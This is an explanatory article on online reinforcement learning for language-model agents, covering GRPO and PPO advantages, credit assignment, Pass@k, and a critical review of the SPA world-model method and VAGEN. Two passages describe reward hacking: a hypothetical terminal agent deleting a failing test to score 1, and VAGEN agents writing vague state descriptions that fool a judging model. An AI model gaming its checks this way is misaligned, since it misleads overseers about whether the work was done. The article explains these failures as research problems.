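# Reward overfitting and credit assignment in online reinforcement learning for language-model agents

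## How online reinforcement learning trains a language-model agent

Reinforcement learning trains a system by giving each attempt a numerical score and adjusting the system so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. A language-model agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools. The model writes text that includes a command, and a surrounding program executes the command and adds the result to the model's input. The model then writes again, and the loop continues until it signals that the task is finished or runs out of turns. Agents of this kind repair software, search the web and play text games.

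Online reinforcement learning (online RL) trains a model on attempts it has just generated, weighted by the reward they earned. The main alternative, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), trains a model to reproduce given text token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one). SFT therefore needs someone to supply good examples, while online RL needs only a way to score attempts. For many tasks scoring is much easier. Checking whether a program passes its tests, for example, takes far less work than writing out the ideal sequence of commands for fixing it. Online RL also has a reputation for two problems, which Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025) named in *Internalizing World Models via Self-Play Finetuning for Agentic RL* when they claimed that their method, SPA, avoids "the reward overfitting and credit-assignment brittleness common in online RL". The arithmetic of a single training update best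 shows where these problems could come from.

### One update, from task to changed probabilities

Suppose a hypothetical agent working in a Linux terminal has ten turns to repair a small program whose tests fail. A turn is one action by the agent and the environment's response. For example, the agent asks for a list of files, and the terminal prints it. A trajectory, or rollout, is one complete attempt, including all the reasoning, commands and output.

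Training alternates between two phases, which Wolfe's *Agentic RL* calls rollouts and policy updates. The "policy" is the model in its role of choosing actions. In the rollout phase, the model attempts the same task several times, eight in this example. The attempts differ because the model picks each token partly at random. One opens the failing test first, another reads the documentation, and a third reinstalls a package. Each attempt runs in its own copy of the environment, so deleting a file in one doesn't affect the others.

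The record of an attempt alternates between actions, which the model writes, and observations, which the environment returns. The observations influence the model's next actions, but the standard training loss covers only the action tokens, as Shrivastava, Kauffmann and colleagues (2026) point out for terminal agents in *ECHO*.

When an attempt ends, a checker runs the tests and returns 1 if they all pass and 0 otherwise. This number is the outcome reward, and it contains no information about which turns helped or hurt.

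A raw 0 or 1 makes a poor training signal, because a success means something different on a task the agent almost always solves than on one it almost never does. The procedure therefore converts the reward into an advantage, which measures how much better an action or trajectory did than some baseline. The most common algorithm for agents is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), and it takes the baseline from the other attempts at the same task. For a group of $G$ trajectories with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of trajectory $i$ is

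$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Suppose two of the eight attempts succeed. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} \approx 0.433$. Each success has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433, or about +1.73, and each failure has (0 − 0.25)/0.433, or about −0.58. The two large positive numbers exactly balance the six small negative ones. (The decimals depend on the convention for the standard deviation, a point that *OR Else* (2026) flags. Software that divides by seven instead of eight when it averages the squared deviations gets +1.62 and −0.54.)

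The model assigned a probability to each token it wrote, given everything before it. The update changes the model's weights to make tokens from the two successful attempts more probable in their contexts and tokens from the six failures less probable. It weights these changes by the advantage, so each success has a stronger effect than each failure. GRPO therefore resembles SFT on the model's own attempts. Wolfe observes in *Agentic World Models* that if every token had the same positive advantage, the loss would equal the supervised loss up to a constant factor.

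Large updates can ruin a model, so GRPO limits them with a method from an older algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO). PPO, introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017), tracks the ratio between a token's new probability and its old one, and removes the incentive to push that ratio outside a narrow band, such as 0.8 to 1.2. If a token had probability 0.30, the incentive to raise it after a successful attempt ends at 0.36, and the incentive to lower it after a failed attempt ends at 0.24. The original GRPO also penalises the model for drifting too far from a fixed reference copy of itself.

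After the update, the changed model attempts the next batch of tasks. Training is called "online" because of this feedback, in which the model's current behavior determines what data it will learn from next. If an agent has stopped trying some approach, it also stops producing evidence about whether that approach works.

### Groups without contrast

If all eight attempts in the example fail instead, every reward equals the mean of 0. The standard deviation is also 0, so the formula divides zero by zero. Software usually avoids this error by adding a tiny constant to the denominator, which makes the advantage 0 for all eight attempts. The model therefore doesn't change, even though some of the eighty commands and eighty terminal responses may reveal a lot about the program. The same thing happens when all eight attempts succeed.

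*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) calls these silent groups, and they are common when tasks are very easy or very hard for the agent. If an agent solves a task 5% of the time, the chance that eight attempts all fail is $0.95^8$, or about 66%. At a success rate of 50%, the chance of a silent group is below 1%. A widely used remedy, from *DAPO* (2025), is to discard silent groups and keep sampling until every group in the batch contains both successes and failures. Every group then provides a training signal, but the discarded attempts go unused. The remedy can't help with a task that the agent never solves.

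Dividing by the standard deviation also distorts the weighting of mixed groups. With one success in eight, the standard deviation is 0.331, so the division multiplies every difference from the mean by about three. In an evenly split group, the factor is two. Tasks that the agent nearly always fails or nearly always solves therefore gain weight relative to tasks with more even results. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) identifies this as a bias in GRPO, along with another that comes from dividing each attempt's loss by its length. Because of that second bias, a failed attempt of 4,000 tokens incurs only a quarter of the penalty per token that a failed attempt of 1,000 tokens does. A variant called Dr. GRPO drops the division by the standard deviation and corrects the length term. In the example of two successes in eight, its advantages are +0.75 for each success and −0.25 for each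 failure.

### Who gets the blame for a failed attempt

Credit assignment means working out which actions in a trajectory caused its success or failure. GRPO with an outcome reward gives every token of a trajectory the same advantage, so it does not assign credit to individual actions.

In one of the six failures, the agent lists the files at turn 1, then reads the failing test and finds the faulty function at turn 2. At turn 3 it overwrites a configuration file that the program needs in order to start. From turn 4 to turn 10 it competently repairs the function and reruns the tests, but the program no longer starts and the final score is 0. The advantage of −0.58 applies to all ten turns, so the update discourages the nine sound turns, including reading the failing test, as strongly as it discourages overwriting the file. Similarly, a mistake that the agent later recovers from in a successful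 attempt receives an advantage of +1.73, so the update encourages it.

This crude rule works through averaging. If all eight attempts open with the identical command, that command receives two pushes of +1.73 and six of −0.58, which cancel (leaving length effects aside), so the model's first move doesn't change. Training changes the model's choices only where attempts diverge, and over many groups good choices appear more often in the successful attempts. But attempts at a long task soon diverge completely. By turn 6, probably no two share a context, so nothing cancels within the group and the averaging has to happen across many updates, with noise that grows as trajectories get longer. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment, puts typical agent trajectories at 10 to more than 100 turns. Credit-assignment brittleness means learning that fails or becomes unstable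 because credit goes to the wrong actions or is too noisy.

PPO usually trains a second network, called the critic, which GRPO leaves out. The critic estimates the expected reward from each point in a trajectory, which is the chance of eventual success if the reward is 1 or 0. An action deserves credit if it raises this estimate and blame if it lowers it. Here is the failed attempt again, with invented estimates of the kind a good critic might give.

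| Turn | Estimate before | Estimate after | Change | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: lists the files | 0.25 | 0.30 | +0.05 | −0.58 |
| 2: reads the failing test | 0.30 | 0.40 | +0.10 | −0.58 |
| 3: overwrites the configuration file | 0.40 | 0.05 | −0.35 | −0.58 |
| 4 to 9: repairs the function, reruns tests | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 each | −0.58 each |
| 10: declares the task finished | 0.05 | 0 (final score) | −0.05 | −0.58 |

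The changes add up to −0.25, the final score of 0 minus the initial estimate of 0.25. GRPO computes the same value before dividing by the standard deviation. GRPO assigns the whole sum to every turn, whereas the critic splits it among the turns, assigning most of it to turn 3.

In PPO's notation the change at step $t$ is $\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$, where $V$ is the critic's estimate, $r_t$ is any reward at that step and $\gamma$ is a discount on later rewards (1 in the table). PPO usually blends each change with the ones that follow it:

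$$\hat{A}_t = \delta_t + (\gamma\lambda)\,\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

With $\lambda = 0$, the advantage is the "Change" column, which is only as accurate as the critic's estimates. With $\lambda = 1$, it is the final score minus the estimate before the action. Turn 3 would then get −0.40 and the turns after it −0.05 each, but the two good opening turns would get −0.25 and −0.30, because the later failure counts against them. As $\lambda$ rises from 0 to 1, the critic's errors affect the advantage less and the results of later actions affect it more. For simplicity, the table uses one estimate per turn, whereas PPO normally uses one per token. Hou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, adapt the per-token version to agents by skipping the observations, so that the end of one action connects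 directly to the start of the next.

A critic takes a lot of memory and compute, since it is typically about as large as the model it serves. It also has to learn its estimates from the same sparse final scores. *DeepSeekMath* gives both points as reasons for doing without one. An untrained critic would fill the "Change" column with noise, and the model would learn from it. To avoid this, Hou and colleagues train the critic in advance and then update it twice for each update of the model. *Li²SAO* (2026) uses GRPO-style group comparison until the critic has warmed up. Developers still use GRPO more often, according to Wolfe, though some have gone back to PPO for long tasks. One example is the open model GLM-5.2, whose developers split very long attempts into pieces for training. The attempts in a group then had unequal numbers of pieces, which made group comparison awkward.

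### Pass@1 and Pass@k

Whether training has made an agent better depends on how many tries one counts. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k sampled attempts at a task succeeds, so Pass@1 is the ordinary success rate. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, gave the standard way to estimate it. Sample $n$ attempts per task, with $n$ at least as large as $k$, count the $c$ that succeed, and average over tasks

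$$\text{Pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction is the share of all possible selections of $k$ attempts that contain only failures. For the terminal agent, with eight attempts and two successes, Pass@4 is 1 − 15/70, or about 0.79. Computing $1 - 0.75^4$ from the observed success rate of 0.25 gives 0.68, and this shortcut underestimates Pass@k on average. According to *Beyond Pass@k* (2026), the proper estimator requires attempts that are independent draws from the model, and $n$ should be comfortably larger than $k$.

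Training can raise Pass@1 while lowering Pass@k. An agent that always solves 40 of 100 tasks and never solves the other 60 has a Pass@1 of 0.40 and the same Pass@8, because extra tries never help. An agent that solves each of the 100 tasks 15% of the time has a Pass@1 of only 0.15, but its Pass@8 is $1 - 0.85^8$, or about 0.73. Training that turned the second agent into the first would more than double Pass@1 and cut Pass@8 by almost half.

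The reliable agent is better for somebody who needs one answer now. The erratic agent is better for further training, at least with groups of eight, because Pass@8 is then the chance that a group contains any success. About 73% of the erratic agent's groups would provide a training signal. The reliable agent's groups would provide none, because the answers in each group would be all correct or all incorrect, so GRPO could not improve the agent further on those tasks.

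### Three meanings of reward overfitting

Reward overfitting is improvement on the training reward that does not reflect broader ability. People use the phrase for at least three different things, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

Narrowing happens when the agent concentrates on a few rewarded solutions and loses others that it could find before. Suppose an agent can locate a bug either by following the error message or by searching the history of recent changes. Its early successes happen to come from error messages, and after some weeks of training it stops searching the history. It can then no longer find bugs that produce no error message, though it used to find some of them. The usual symptom is a falling Pass@k on familiar kinds of task.

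In environment fitting, the agent improves in its training environments but not in others. For example, a shopping agent might be trained to buy the cheapest suitable item in a practice shop that always lists that item first. The agent learns to click the top result. It buys the right item every time in that shop but overpays in shops that sort by popularity. No number of tests in the practice shop would reveal the problem.

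Reward exploitation means earning reward through a flaw in the scoring without doing the intended task. If the terminal agent can edit the test file, it can delete the failing test and receive a reward of 1. Because the reward is misleading, only an independent check of the work will show what happened. A remedy for one of these problems may do nothing for another. Training in a thousand differently arranged shops would fix the shopping agent's problem, but adding more programs with editable tests would only give the terminal agent more practice at deleting them.

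### World models, and three views of the cure

A world model here is a language model's ability to predict what the environment will return after an action. The term is also used more widely, for instance for systems that generate video or simulate physics. A terminal agent that has deleted a file can use this ability to predict that the next directory listing will not include it. The agent sees only the output of its commands, not the rest of the file system, so predicting that output well requires keeping track of things that are not currently shown.

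World-model training uses the same token-by-token loss as SFT, but its targets are upcoming observations or the environment states behind them. Failed attempts are as useful as successful ones because the terminal's output is equally accurate in both, so silent groups still provide useful training data. World-model training can run alongside RL as an extra term in the loss, as Shrivastava and colleagues do, or it can come before RL. The term "world-model pretraining" usually refers to the second arrangement. This can be confusing because "pretraining" alone means the first and largest stage of building a language model, on huge amounts of general text. World-model pretraining normally takes place after that stage and before RL.

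A critic estimates how likely the agent is to succeed from its current state, while a world model predicts what the terminal will print next. An agent could predict terminal output well and still be unable to identify which turn in a ten-turn task caused it to fail.

Researchers have proposed three ways to address reward overfitting and poor credit assignment. Some argue that the agent pursues reward in an environment it does not yet understand, and that it should learn to predict that environment before RL begins. SPA takes this approach. Others blame the single score spread over dozens of actions and propose assigning credit to individual turns or steps. A third group considers a plain outcome reward good enough if the training tasks are broad and varied. *SPADE* (2026) extends this idea by having the model write new environments to train in.

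## The view that an agent should learn its environment before its reward

Sokoban is a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto marked squares in a walled grid. The player cannot pull, so a box pushed into an unmarked corner is stuck and the puzzle can no longer be solved. Suppose a language model starts online RL on this game without understanding the rows of symbols that represent the board. A few of its attempts succeed by luck, perhaps because the box started directly above its target and the model happened to move down. The update makes moving down more likely. The model can keep earning rewards through habits that suit particular boards without ever learning what a push does.

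On this view, an agent overfits to its reward because it doesn't know its environment well enough. An agent that can predict the result of each move would know several ways to reach the target, and it would depend less on whichever one happened to work first. Wolfe adds that a trajectory has only one outcome reward but many observations to learn from.

Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026) independently reach a similar diagnosis in *Look Before You Leap*. They find that agents often fail in unfamiliar environments through "premature exploitation", or acting on prior knowledge before learning enough about the environment. In *Agent Learning via Early Experience*, models that had first trained on their own experience of an environment performed better after the same RL than models that had not.

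### A theorem about general agents

There is also a mathematical argument that capable agents need a world model. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an agent that can pursue many different goals, each a sequence of up to $n$ sub-goals. On every such goal, its chance of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times the best achievable chance. Let $P$ be the true probability that a given action in a given state leads to a particular next state. The theorem shows that the agent's choices alone are enough to reconstruct an estimate $\hat{P}$ with an error of at most

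$$|\hat{P} - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

The reconstruction works by giving the agent goals that it can satisfy in either of two incompatible ways. The agent's first action shows which way is more likely to succeed, and many such choices together can be used to estimate the probabilities. For an outcome with a probability of 0.5 and an agent with $\delta = 0.1$, the error is at most about 0.11 when $n$ is 51 and about 0.03 when $n$ is 501. Agents that handle longer goals must therefore have more accurate models. The proof assumes a finite, fully visible environment and an agent that never randomises. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) relaxes the assumptions about visibility and randomising, though the reconstruction is less accurate for agents that randomise.

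The theorem holds however the agent was trained, so it gives no reason to learn a world model first. If RL alone produced a sufficiently general agent, that agent would have learned a world model too. But the theorem requires competence at many goals. A Sokoban player has only one kind of goal, and could earn a fair amount of reward with a poor model of the game. Experiments are needed to show whether learning the model first helps such an agent.

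### What SPA's developers claim

SPA is the most detailed test of the idea. In the first version of the paper, from October 2025, one sentence described reward overfitting and credit-assignment brittleness as "common in online RL". Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025) removed that claim from that sentence in the revised version, retitled *Why Do LLM Agents Fail in Exploring New Environments?* The sentence now describes an agent that uses a learned world model to vary its attempts "without reward overfitting or brittle credit assignment". SPA, which originally stood for "Self-Play Agent", now stands for "Self-exPerience Agent".

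Reward overfitting here means a narrowing of the agent's exploration, since the sentence appears in a discussion of Pass@k, which is also the main evidence. Chen and colleagues call this exploration collapse. During RL in an unfamiliar environment, Pass@8 falls while Pass@1 rises slightly. They acknowledge that other researchers had already seen similar narrowing in single-turn tasks such as mathematics. Their contribution is to study it in multi-turn games and attribute it to the agent's poor grasp of the environment's states and rules.

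They measure how unfamiliar an environment is by computing the model's perplexity on the text that represents the environment's states. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain about each token as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model, has a perplexity of 163.9 on Sokoban boards, although each square has only seven possible contents. Its perplexity is 187.1 on FrozenLake, where the player crosses a frozen grid without falling into holes and each square has six possible contents. On a four-by-four Sudoku, where each square has five possible contents, it is 15.5.

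Two other environments describe their states in ordinary English. ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, has a perplexity of 6.0, and WebShop, a simulated online shop, has a perplexity of 11.7. Plain RL raised both Pass@1 and Pass@8 in these two, whereas Pass@8 declined in the three grid games. This fits the diagnosis, but the five environments differ in more than notation, and Chen and colleagues treat perplexity only as a proxy for how familiar the text is to the model. A stronger test is to make the states more familiar and see whether the narrowing stops.

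### How SPA works

SPA first adds coordinates to the state description. A line of text below the grid of symbols gives the row and column of the player, each box and each target. This cuts the perplexity from 163.9 to 19.6 on Sokoban and from 187.1 to 15.4 on FrozenLake. Chen and colleagues call this step "state estimation", which can mislead because the environment supplies the coordinates during play, so the agent doesn't have to estimate them.

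Next, the model, which has not yet been trained on these games, plays the game and produces trajectories. At each turn, it is prompted to write a description of the current board, a plan, a prediction of the board after its moves, and the moves themselves. One turn can contain several moves. Suppose the player is at row 2, column 2, the box is just below at row 3, column 2, and the target is at row 4, column 3. Its plan is to move the player down, left and down again. The first move pushes the box to row 4, and the other two bring the player to the left side of the box, where the player can push it onto the target.

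The model might get the moves right and still predict that the box will stay at row 3. SPA corrects such errors before training. It replaces the model's description of the current board and its prediction of the next one with the true boards from the game, and leaves the plan and the moves as the model wrote them. The model then trains on the corrected text with the supervised loss

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{\sum_i M_i}\sum_i M_i \log p_\theta(\tau_i \mid \tau_{<i})$$

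Here $\tau_i$ is a token of the trajectory and $\tau_{<i}$ is everything before it. The mask $M_i$ is 1 for tokens in the model's reasoning and moves, and 0 for text from the environment. Minimising the loss raises the probability of the true boards. It also raises the probability of the model's original plans and moves, including bad ones, because SPA does not select trajectories by reward. The model trains for five passes over a small data set of 1,280 samples.

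Finally, the agent trains for 1,000 steps of PPO, with coordinates still in the state description. Each step uses a batch of 32 and eight attempts per starting position. This stage takes about 12 hours on one GPU for the 1.5-billion-parameter model. The code builds on RAGEN, a system for training agents over many turns.

According to *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026), even an ordinary action policy can count as containing a world model, and SPA's world model is close to this kind. The model predicts the next board in the same reasoning that produces its moves, so its predictions depend on the plans it tends to make. Chen and colleagues say they use the world model as a starting point for RL, not as a simulator for trying out moves. They also keep the usual token-by-token loss, which *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) criticises for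 favouring exact wording over a correct account of what happened.

### Results on three grid games

Chen and colleagues compared SPA with plain RL, RL plus coordinates, and their adaptation of VAGEN, a method that rewards correct predictions during RL. The results for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct are below, as percentages (Pass@1 / Pass@8).

| Training | Sokoban | FrozenLake | Sudoku |
|---|---|---|---|
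| None | 16.3 / 47.3 | 17.2 / 49.2 | 1.6 / 11.3 |
| Plain RL | 25.6 / 34.0 | 22.1 / 30.7 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
| RL with coordinates | 52.7 / 53.9 | 27.6 / 34.8 | 39.1 / 72.3 |
| SPA | 59.8 / 69.5 | 70.9 / 75.0 | 59.6 / 94.9 |
| Adapted VAGEN | 44.5 / 50.0 | 37.7 / 43.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 |

SPA has the best scores in every column. It also beats the untrained model on Pass@8, so the trained agent can solve some boards that it previously could not solve within eight tries. With the other three models, which have between 0.5 and 3 billion parameters, SPA also beats both plain RL and RL with coordinates on both measures in all three games.

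The gain from prediction training appears only after the RL stage. With coordinates in the prompt but no training, the 1.5-billion-parameter model scores 15.7 / 43.8 on Sokoban. After the supervised stage, its scores fall to 8.3 / 36.7, likely in part because it has just trained on 1,280 samples of its own mostly unsuccessful play. PPO then raises them to 59.8 / 69.5, well above the scores of the agent that skipped the supervised stage.

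Chen and colleagues also report that their small models outperform GPT-OSS-20B, an open model with about 20 billion parameters. On Sokoban, this is true for Pass@1, where GPT-OSS-20B scores 45.8, but not for Pass@8, where it scores 84.4 and SPA scores 69.5. On FrozenLake, GPT-OSS-20B's Pass@8 is 100. It also had no training on these games. One would expect its wide gap between Pass@1 and Pass@8 from an agent that has many ways to solve a puzzle but no practice choosing among them.

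SPA was tested outside the grid games only once, on ALFWorld with a 0.5-billion-parameter model, where it scored 52.1 / 93.3 against the baseline's 30.4 / 76.5. The researchers used the smallest model because the 1.5-billion-parameter one soon solved nearly all of ALFWorld, and they call the result initial evidence.

### Coordinates or predictions?

SPA adds both coordinates and world-model training to plain RL, so the fair baseline for world-model training is RL with coordinates. The table below splits SPA's improvement in Pass@1 over plain RL into the gain from adding coordinates and the further gain from adding world-model training.

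| Model | Sokoban: coordinates | Sokoban: predictions | FrozenLake: coordinates | FrozenLake: predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | +3.5 | +16.3 | +1.4 | +22.7 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | +27.1 | +7.1 | +5.5 | +43.3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | −5.2 | +23.5 | +17.1 | +16.6 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | +10.4 | +21.4 | +8.5 | +45.5 |

In the abstract's headline example, the 1.5-billion-parameter model on Sokoban, nearly four-fifths of SPA's gain comes from adding coordinates, which make the board legible. This doesn't hold for the other three models, where prediction training contributes more than coordinates on Sokoban. On FrozenLake, prediction training contributes most of the gain in three of the four models and about half in the fourth. The 3-billion-parameter model does worse on Sokoban with coordinates than without, which contradicts the paper's statement that RL with coordinates beats plain RL for every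 model.

Most of the ablations, in which Chen and colleagues remove or alter one ingredient at a time, use the 1.5-billion-parameter model on Sokoban. With prediction training but no coordinates, the agent scores 36.3 on Pass@1 and 40.6 on Pass@8. Prediction training alone therefore adds about 11 points of Pass@1, but Pass@8 stays below the untrained model's 47.3. Without the coordinates, SPA reduced the narrowing on this game but did not remove it.

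In the most informative ablation, Chen and colleagues kept the supervised stage but replaced the current and next boards in the training text with a masking token and excluded those tokens from the loss. The model still trained on its own plans and moves, but RL afterwards did no better than it would have without the supervised stage. The benefit therefore comes from the board states in the training text rather than from extra fine-tuning in the same format.

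The states and coordinates also have to be accurate. A model first trained on its own uncorrected descriptions and predictions reached only 39.2 / 44.2 after RL, compared with 52.7 / 53.9 without the supervised stage. When Chen and colleagues gave the agent random coordinates during RL, both measures stagnated at low levels, even though the agent could still read the correct grid of symbols.

Without coordinates, the agent scores 28.9 / 37.3 with a prediction but no separate written plan, and 36.3 / 40.6 with both a prediction and a plan. Chen and colleagues compare these with 25.6 / 34.0 for a variant with a plan but no prediction. Those are the scores of plain RL, which has no supervised stage, so the difference between 25.6 and 36.3 combines the effect of the predictions with the effect of fine-tuning in general, although Chen and colleagues describe the comparison as free of confounds.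 The masking experiment separates the two effects better.

### How much the recipe matters

The amount of supervised training makes a large difference. After one pass through the data, the final agent scores 29.2 / 52.7, below the 52.7 / 53.9 of RL with coordinates alone, so a developer who stopped there would have concluded that learning the environment first does harm. After five passes, the agent scores 59.8 / 69.5. It also finishes in fewer actions, averaging 6.44 after five passes compared with 8.47 after one. Chen and colleagues tried no more than five passes, so the best number may be higher.

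The source of the data matters too. In one variant, a program chose random moves and attached the same sentence of reasoning to each. Five passes through this data led to 20.2 / 50.0, and one pass led to almost nothing. Chen and colleagues conclude that the trajectories must come from a reasonably competent player, which is plausible because random moves rarely reach the later stages of a puzzle. However, the supervised loss covers the moves and reasoning as well as the boards, so the model was also trained to move at random and repeat one sentence. The experiment can't separate the effect of poor coverage of the game from the effect of training on bad moves. Applying the loss only to the boards would separate them.

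Llama-3.2-1B often failed to follow the required output format when it generated its own data. Discarding the malformed samples made training more stable and raised both Pass@1 and Pass@8. Malformed output is a practical weakness of any method in which a weak model writes its own training data.

SPA also works with GRPO in place of PPO, but it helps much more on FrozenLake than on Sokoban. On FrozenLake it scores 74.1 / 80.6, against 31.3 / 34.8 for RL with coordinates. On Sokoban the scores are 42.2 / 52.5 against 40.5 / 45.9, so prediction training adds only 1.7 points of Pass@1. Plain GRPO without coordinates ended at zero on both games, even on boards that the model could solve before training, so that run evidently broke down and is a poor baseline.

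### The comparison with VAGEN

If predicting the environment is useful, one could reward good predictions during RL. *VAGEN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) does this with a 3-billion-parameter vision-language model that receives the games as images. At each turn, the model describes the current state and predicts the next one. Another language model compares both with the true states, and the agent receives extra reward for being right. *VAGEN* also changes credit assignment by first computing an advantage for each turn, then passing it back through the turn's tokens.

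In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the untrained model solved 14% of Sokoban puzzles. RL with the describe-and-predict format raised this to 61%, and adding the prediction reward and turn-level credit raised it to 79%. On FrozenLake, the corresponding figures were 14%, 71% and 74%. These results are not comparable with SPA's, because the model reads images and is twice the size of Qwen2.5-1.5B, and because Wang and colleagues turned off the slippery ice that sometimes sends a FrozenLake player in an unintended direction, whereas SPA's prompts include a warning about it.

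Chen and colleagues reimplemented VAGEN on their own games and report that it "yields little improvement". In their table, however, the adapted VAGEN has a higher Pass@1 than RL with coordinates on FrozenLake for all four models and on Sokoban for three of the four. With the 0.5-billion-parameter model on Sokoban, it nearly matches SPA, at 33.3 / 44.9 against 36.7 / 45.3. On Sudoku, no model trained with the adapted VAGEN gets above 0.1% on Pass@1.

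Chen and colleagues mention VAGEN's prompt format and prediction reward but not its turn-level credit assignment, so their adaptation also seems to leave out half of the method. Wang and colleagues had found that the prediction reward alone gave consistent gains, but that crude credit assignment limited those gains. SPA has therefore beaten a prediction reward combined with ordinary PPO, but no one has compared it with the full VAGEN method on equal terms.

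Chen and colleagues tentatively suggest that supervised training works better than a prediction reward because a second reward interferes with the first. VAGEN's experiments suggest another reason. Some of its agents learned to exploit the prediction reward by writing generic descriptions that the judging model accepted but that contained little information about the board. This was most evident with turn-level credit, which made the agents better at maximising reward. SPA's supervised stage gives no reward for predictions, so the agent cannot exploit one in this way.

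Wang and colleagues also compared several formats for the agent's reasoning, and the results partly match the split between Sokoban and FrozenLake. Agents that predicted the next state without describing the current one solved 76% of FrozenLake tasks, against 68% for agents that reasoned freely. On Sokoban the same change lowered success from 57% to 41%. This may be because a FrozenLake player moves only itself, so predicting the next state is most of the problem, while a Sokoban agent gains little from predicting if it has misread where the boxes and walls are.

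### Does SPA prevent narrowing?

According to the diagnosis, plain RL narrows an agent's behavior in unfamiliar environments, and SPA prevents this. This can be checked against the Pass@8 scores of all four models.

| Model | Sokoban: untrained | Plain RL | SPA | FrozenLake: untrained | Plain RL | SPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 25.8 | 35.9 | 45.3 | 32.8 | 30.1 | 65.6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 47.3 | 34.0 | 69.5 | 49.2 | 30.7 | 75.0 |
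| Qwen2.5-3B | 35.9 | 35.5 | 58.2 | 26.9 | 16.0 | 46.1 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 33.2 | 39.8 | 68.0 | 41.0 | 24.6 | 71.1 |

On Sokoban, plain RL clearly lowers Pass@8 in only one of the four models. It raises Pass@8 in two and barely changes it in the other, so the collapse has more to do with Qwen2.5-1.5B than with the game. FrozenLake supports the diagnosis much better, since Pass@8 falls in all four models, though the smallest model's drop is under three points. Sudoku adds little evidence because three of the four models never solved a puzzle before training, so their Pass@8 could not fall.

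FrozenLake also gives the best evidence that prediction training prevents the decline. Adding coordinates makes the states readable, but Pass@8 still falls under RL, from 51.2 to 34.8 for Qwen2.5-1.5B and from 43.0 to 29.7 for Llama-3.2-1B. With the same coordinates, also training the models to predict how the states change brings Pass@8 to 75.0 and 71.1, respectively.

An agent can have a higher Pass@8 and still solve only a narrow set of boards. On Sokoban, RL with coordinates gives Qwen2.5-1.5B a Pass@1 of 52.7 and a Pass@8 of 53.9, so seven more attempts solve almost no additional boards. This agent solves about half the boards nearly every time and the rest almost never. SPA's gap is wider, at 59.8 against 69.5, but still small. Its agent fails all eight attempts on about three boards in ten, whereas an agent with a 59.8% chance on every board would have a Pass@8 of 99.9%. On the boards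 it fails, further RL with groups of eight would have no successes to contrast with the failures.

Chen and colleagues also measured Pass@k on Sokoban at much larger values of k. It rose until step 400, even at k = 1,024. They contrast this with RL on mathematics, where the untrained model tends to score higher than the trained one at large k. Between steps 400 and 1,000, Pass@k fell again at the larger values of k. They interpret the rise and fall as exploration followed by exploitation. The fall also means that an agent with a world model can come to produce a narrower range of solutions if RL goes on long enough, so SPA may delay this narrowing and let it start from a higher Pass@k.

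In the revised paper they add measurements of the trajectories themselves, because Pass@k is only an indirect sign of exploration. One is the successful-path coverage ratio,

$$\rho = \frac{\text{distinct states on at least one successful trajectory}}{\text{distinct states visited}}$$

On Sokoban, 5 of 40 distinct states lie on a successful path with plain RL ($\rho = 0.125$), compared with 12 of 25 with SPA ($\rho = 0.480$). On FrozenLake, the count changes from 9 of 32 ($\rho = 0.281$) to 18 of 23 ($\rho = 0.783$). Chen and colleagues describe this as more useful exploration, though not more exploration overall.

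The absolute numbers of useful states are small, but they do support them. The ratio can't show narrowing, because an agent that took the same winning path every time would score a perfect 1, and almost anything that raises the success rate will raise the ratio. Their other measure, the number of edits needed to turn one sequence of actions into another, is more relevant. By this measure, SPA's sampled attempts differ from each other more than those of plain RL.

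### Does SPA improve credit assignment?

The claim that SPA avoids brittle credit assignment is less well supported. SPA does not change the reward or how PPO divides it among actions. In the first version of the paper, Chen and colleagues cite older work in which agents with explicit world models assigned credit better, but those agents used their models to simulate the consequences of actions, which SPA doesn't do. They also take the failure of agents given random coordinates as a sign that true coordinates help with credit assignment. But random coordinates contradict the grid the agent sees, which is enough to explain poor play.

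None of the experiments measures credit assignment directly, although Sokoban is well suited to this. Pushing a box into a corner usually makes the puzzle unsolvable. Researchers could check whether the critic's estimate drops at that push, and whether it drops more sharply in an agent with prediction training. They could also restart the game many times from a state in the middle of a trajectory and compare the critic's estimate with the actual success rate.

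The GRPO results are indirect evidence against the claim. GRPO doesn't assign credit to individual turns, so better credit assignment can't explain any improvement under it. Yet prediction training adds 42.8 points of Pass@1 on FrozenLake under GRPO, almost exactly the 43.3 it adds under PPO. The simplest explanation is that SPA gives RL a better starting model, which then learns well even when credit is assigned crudely. If so, SPA reduces the harm from poor credit assignment but doesn't make the assignment more accurate.

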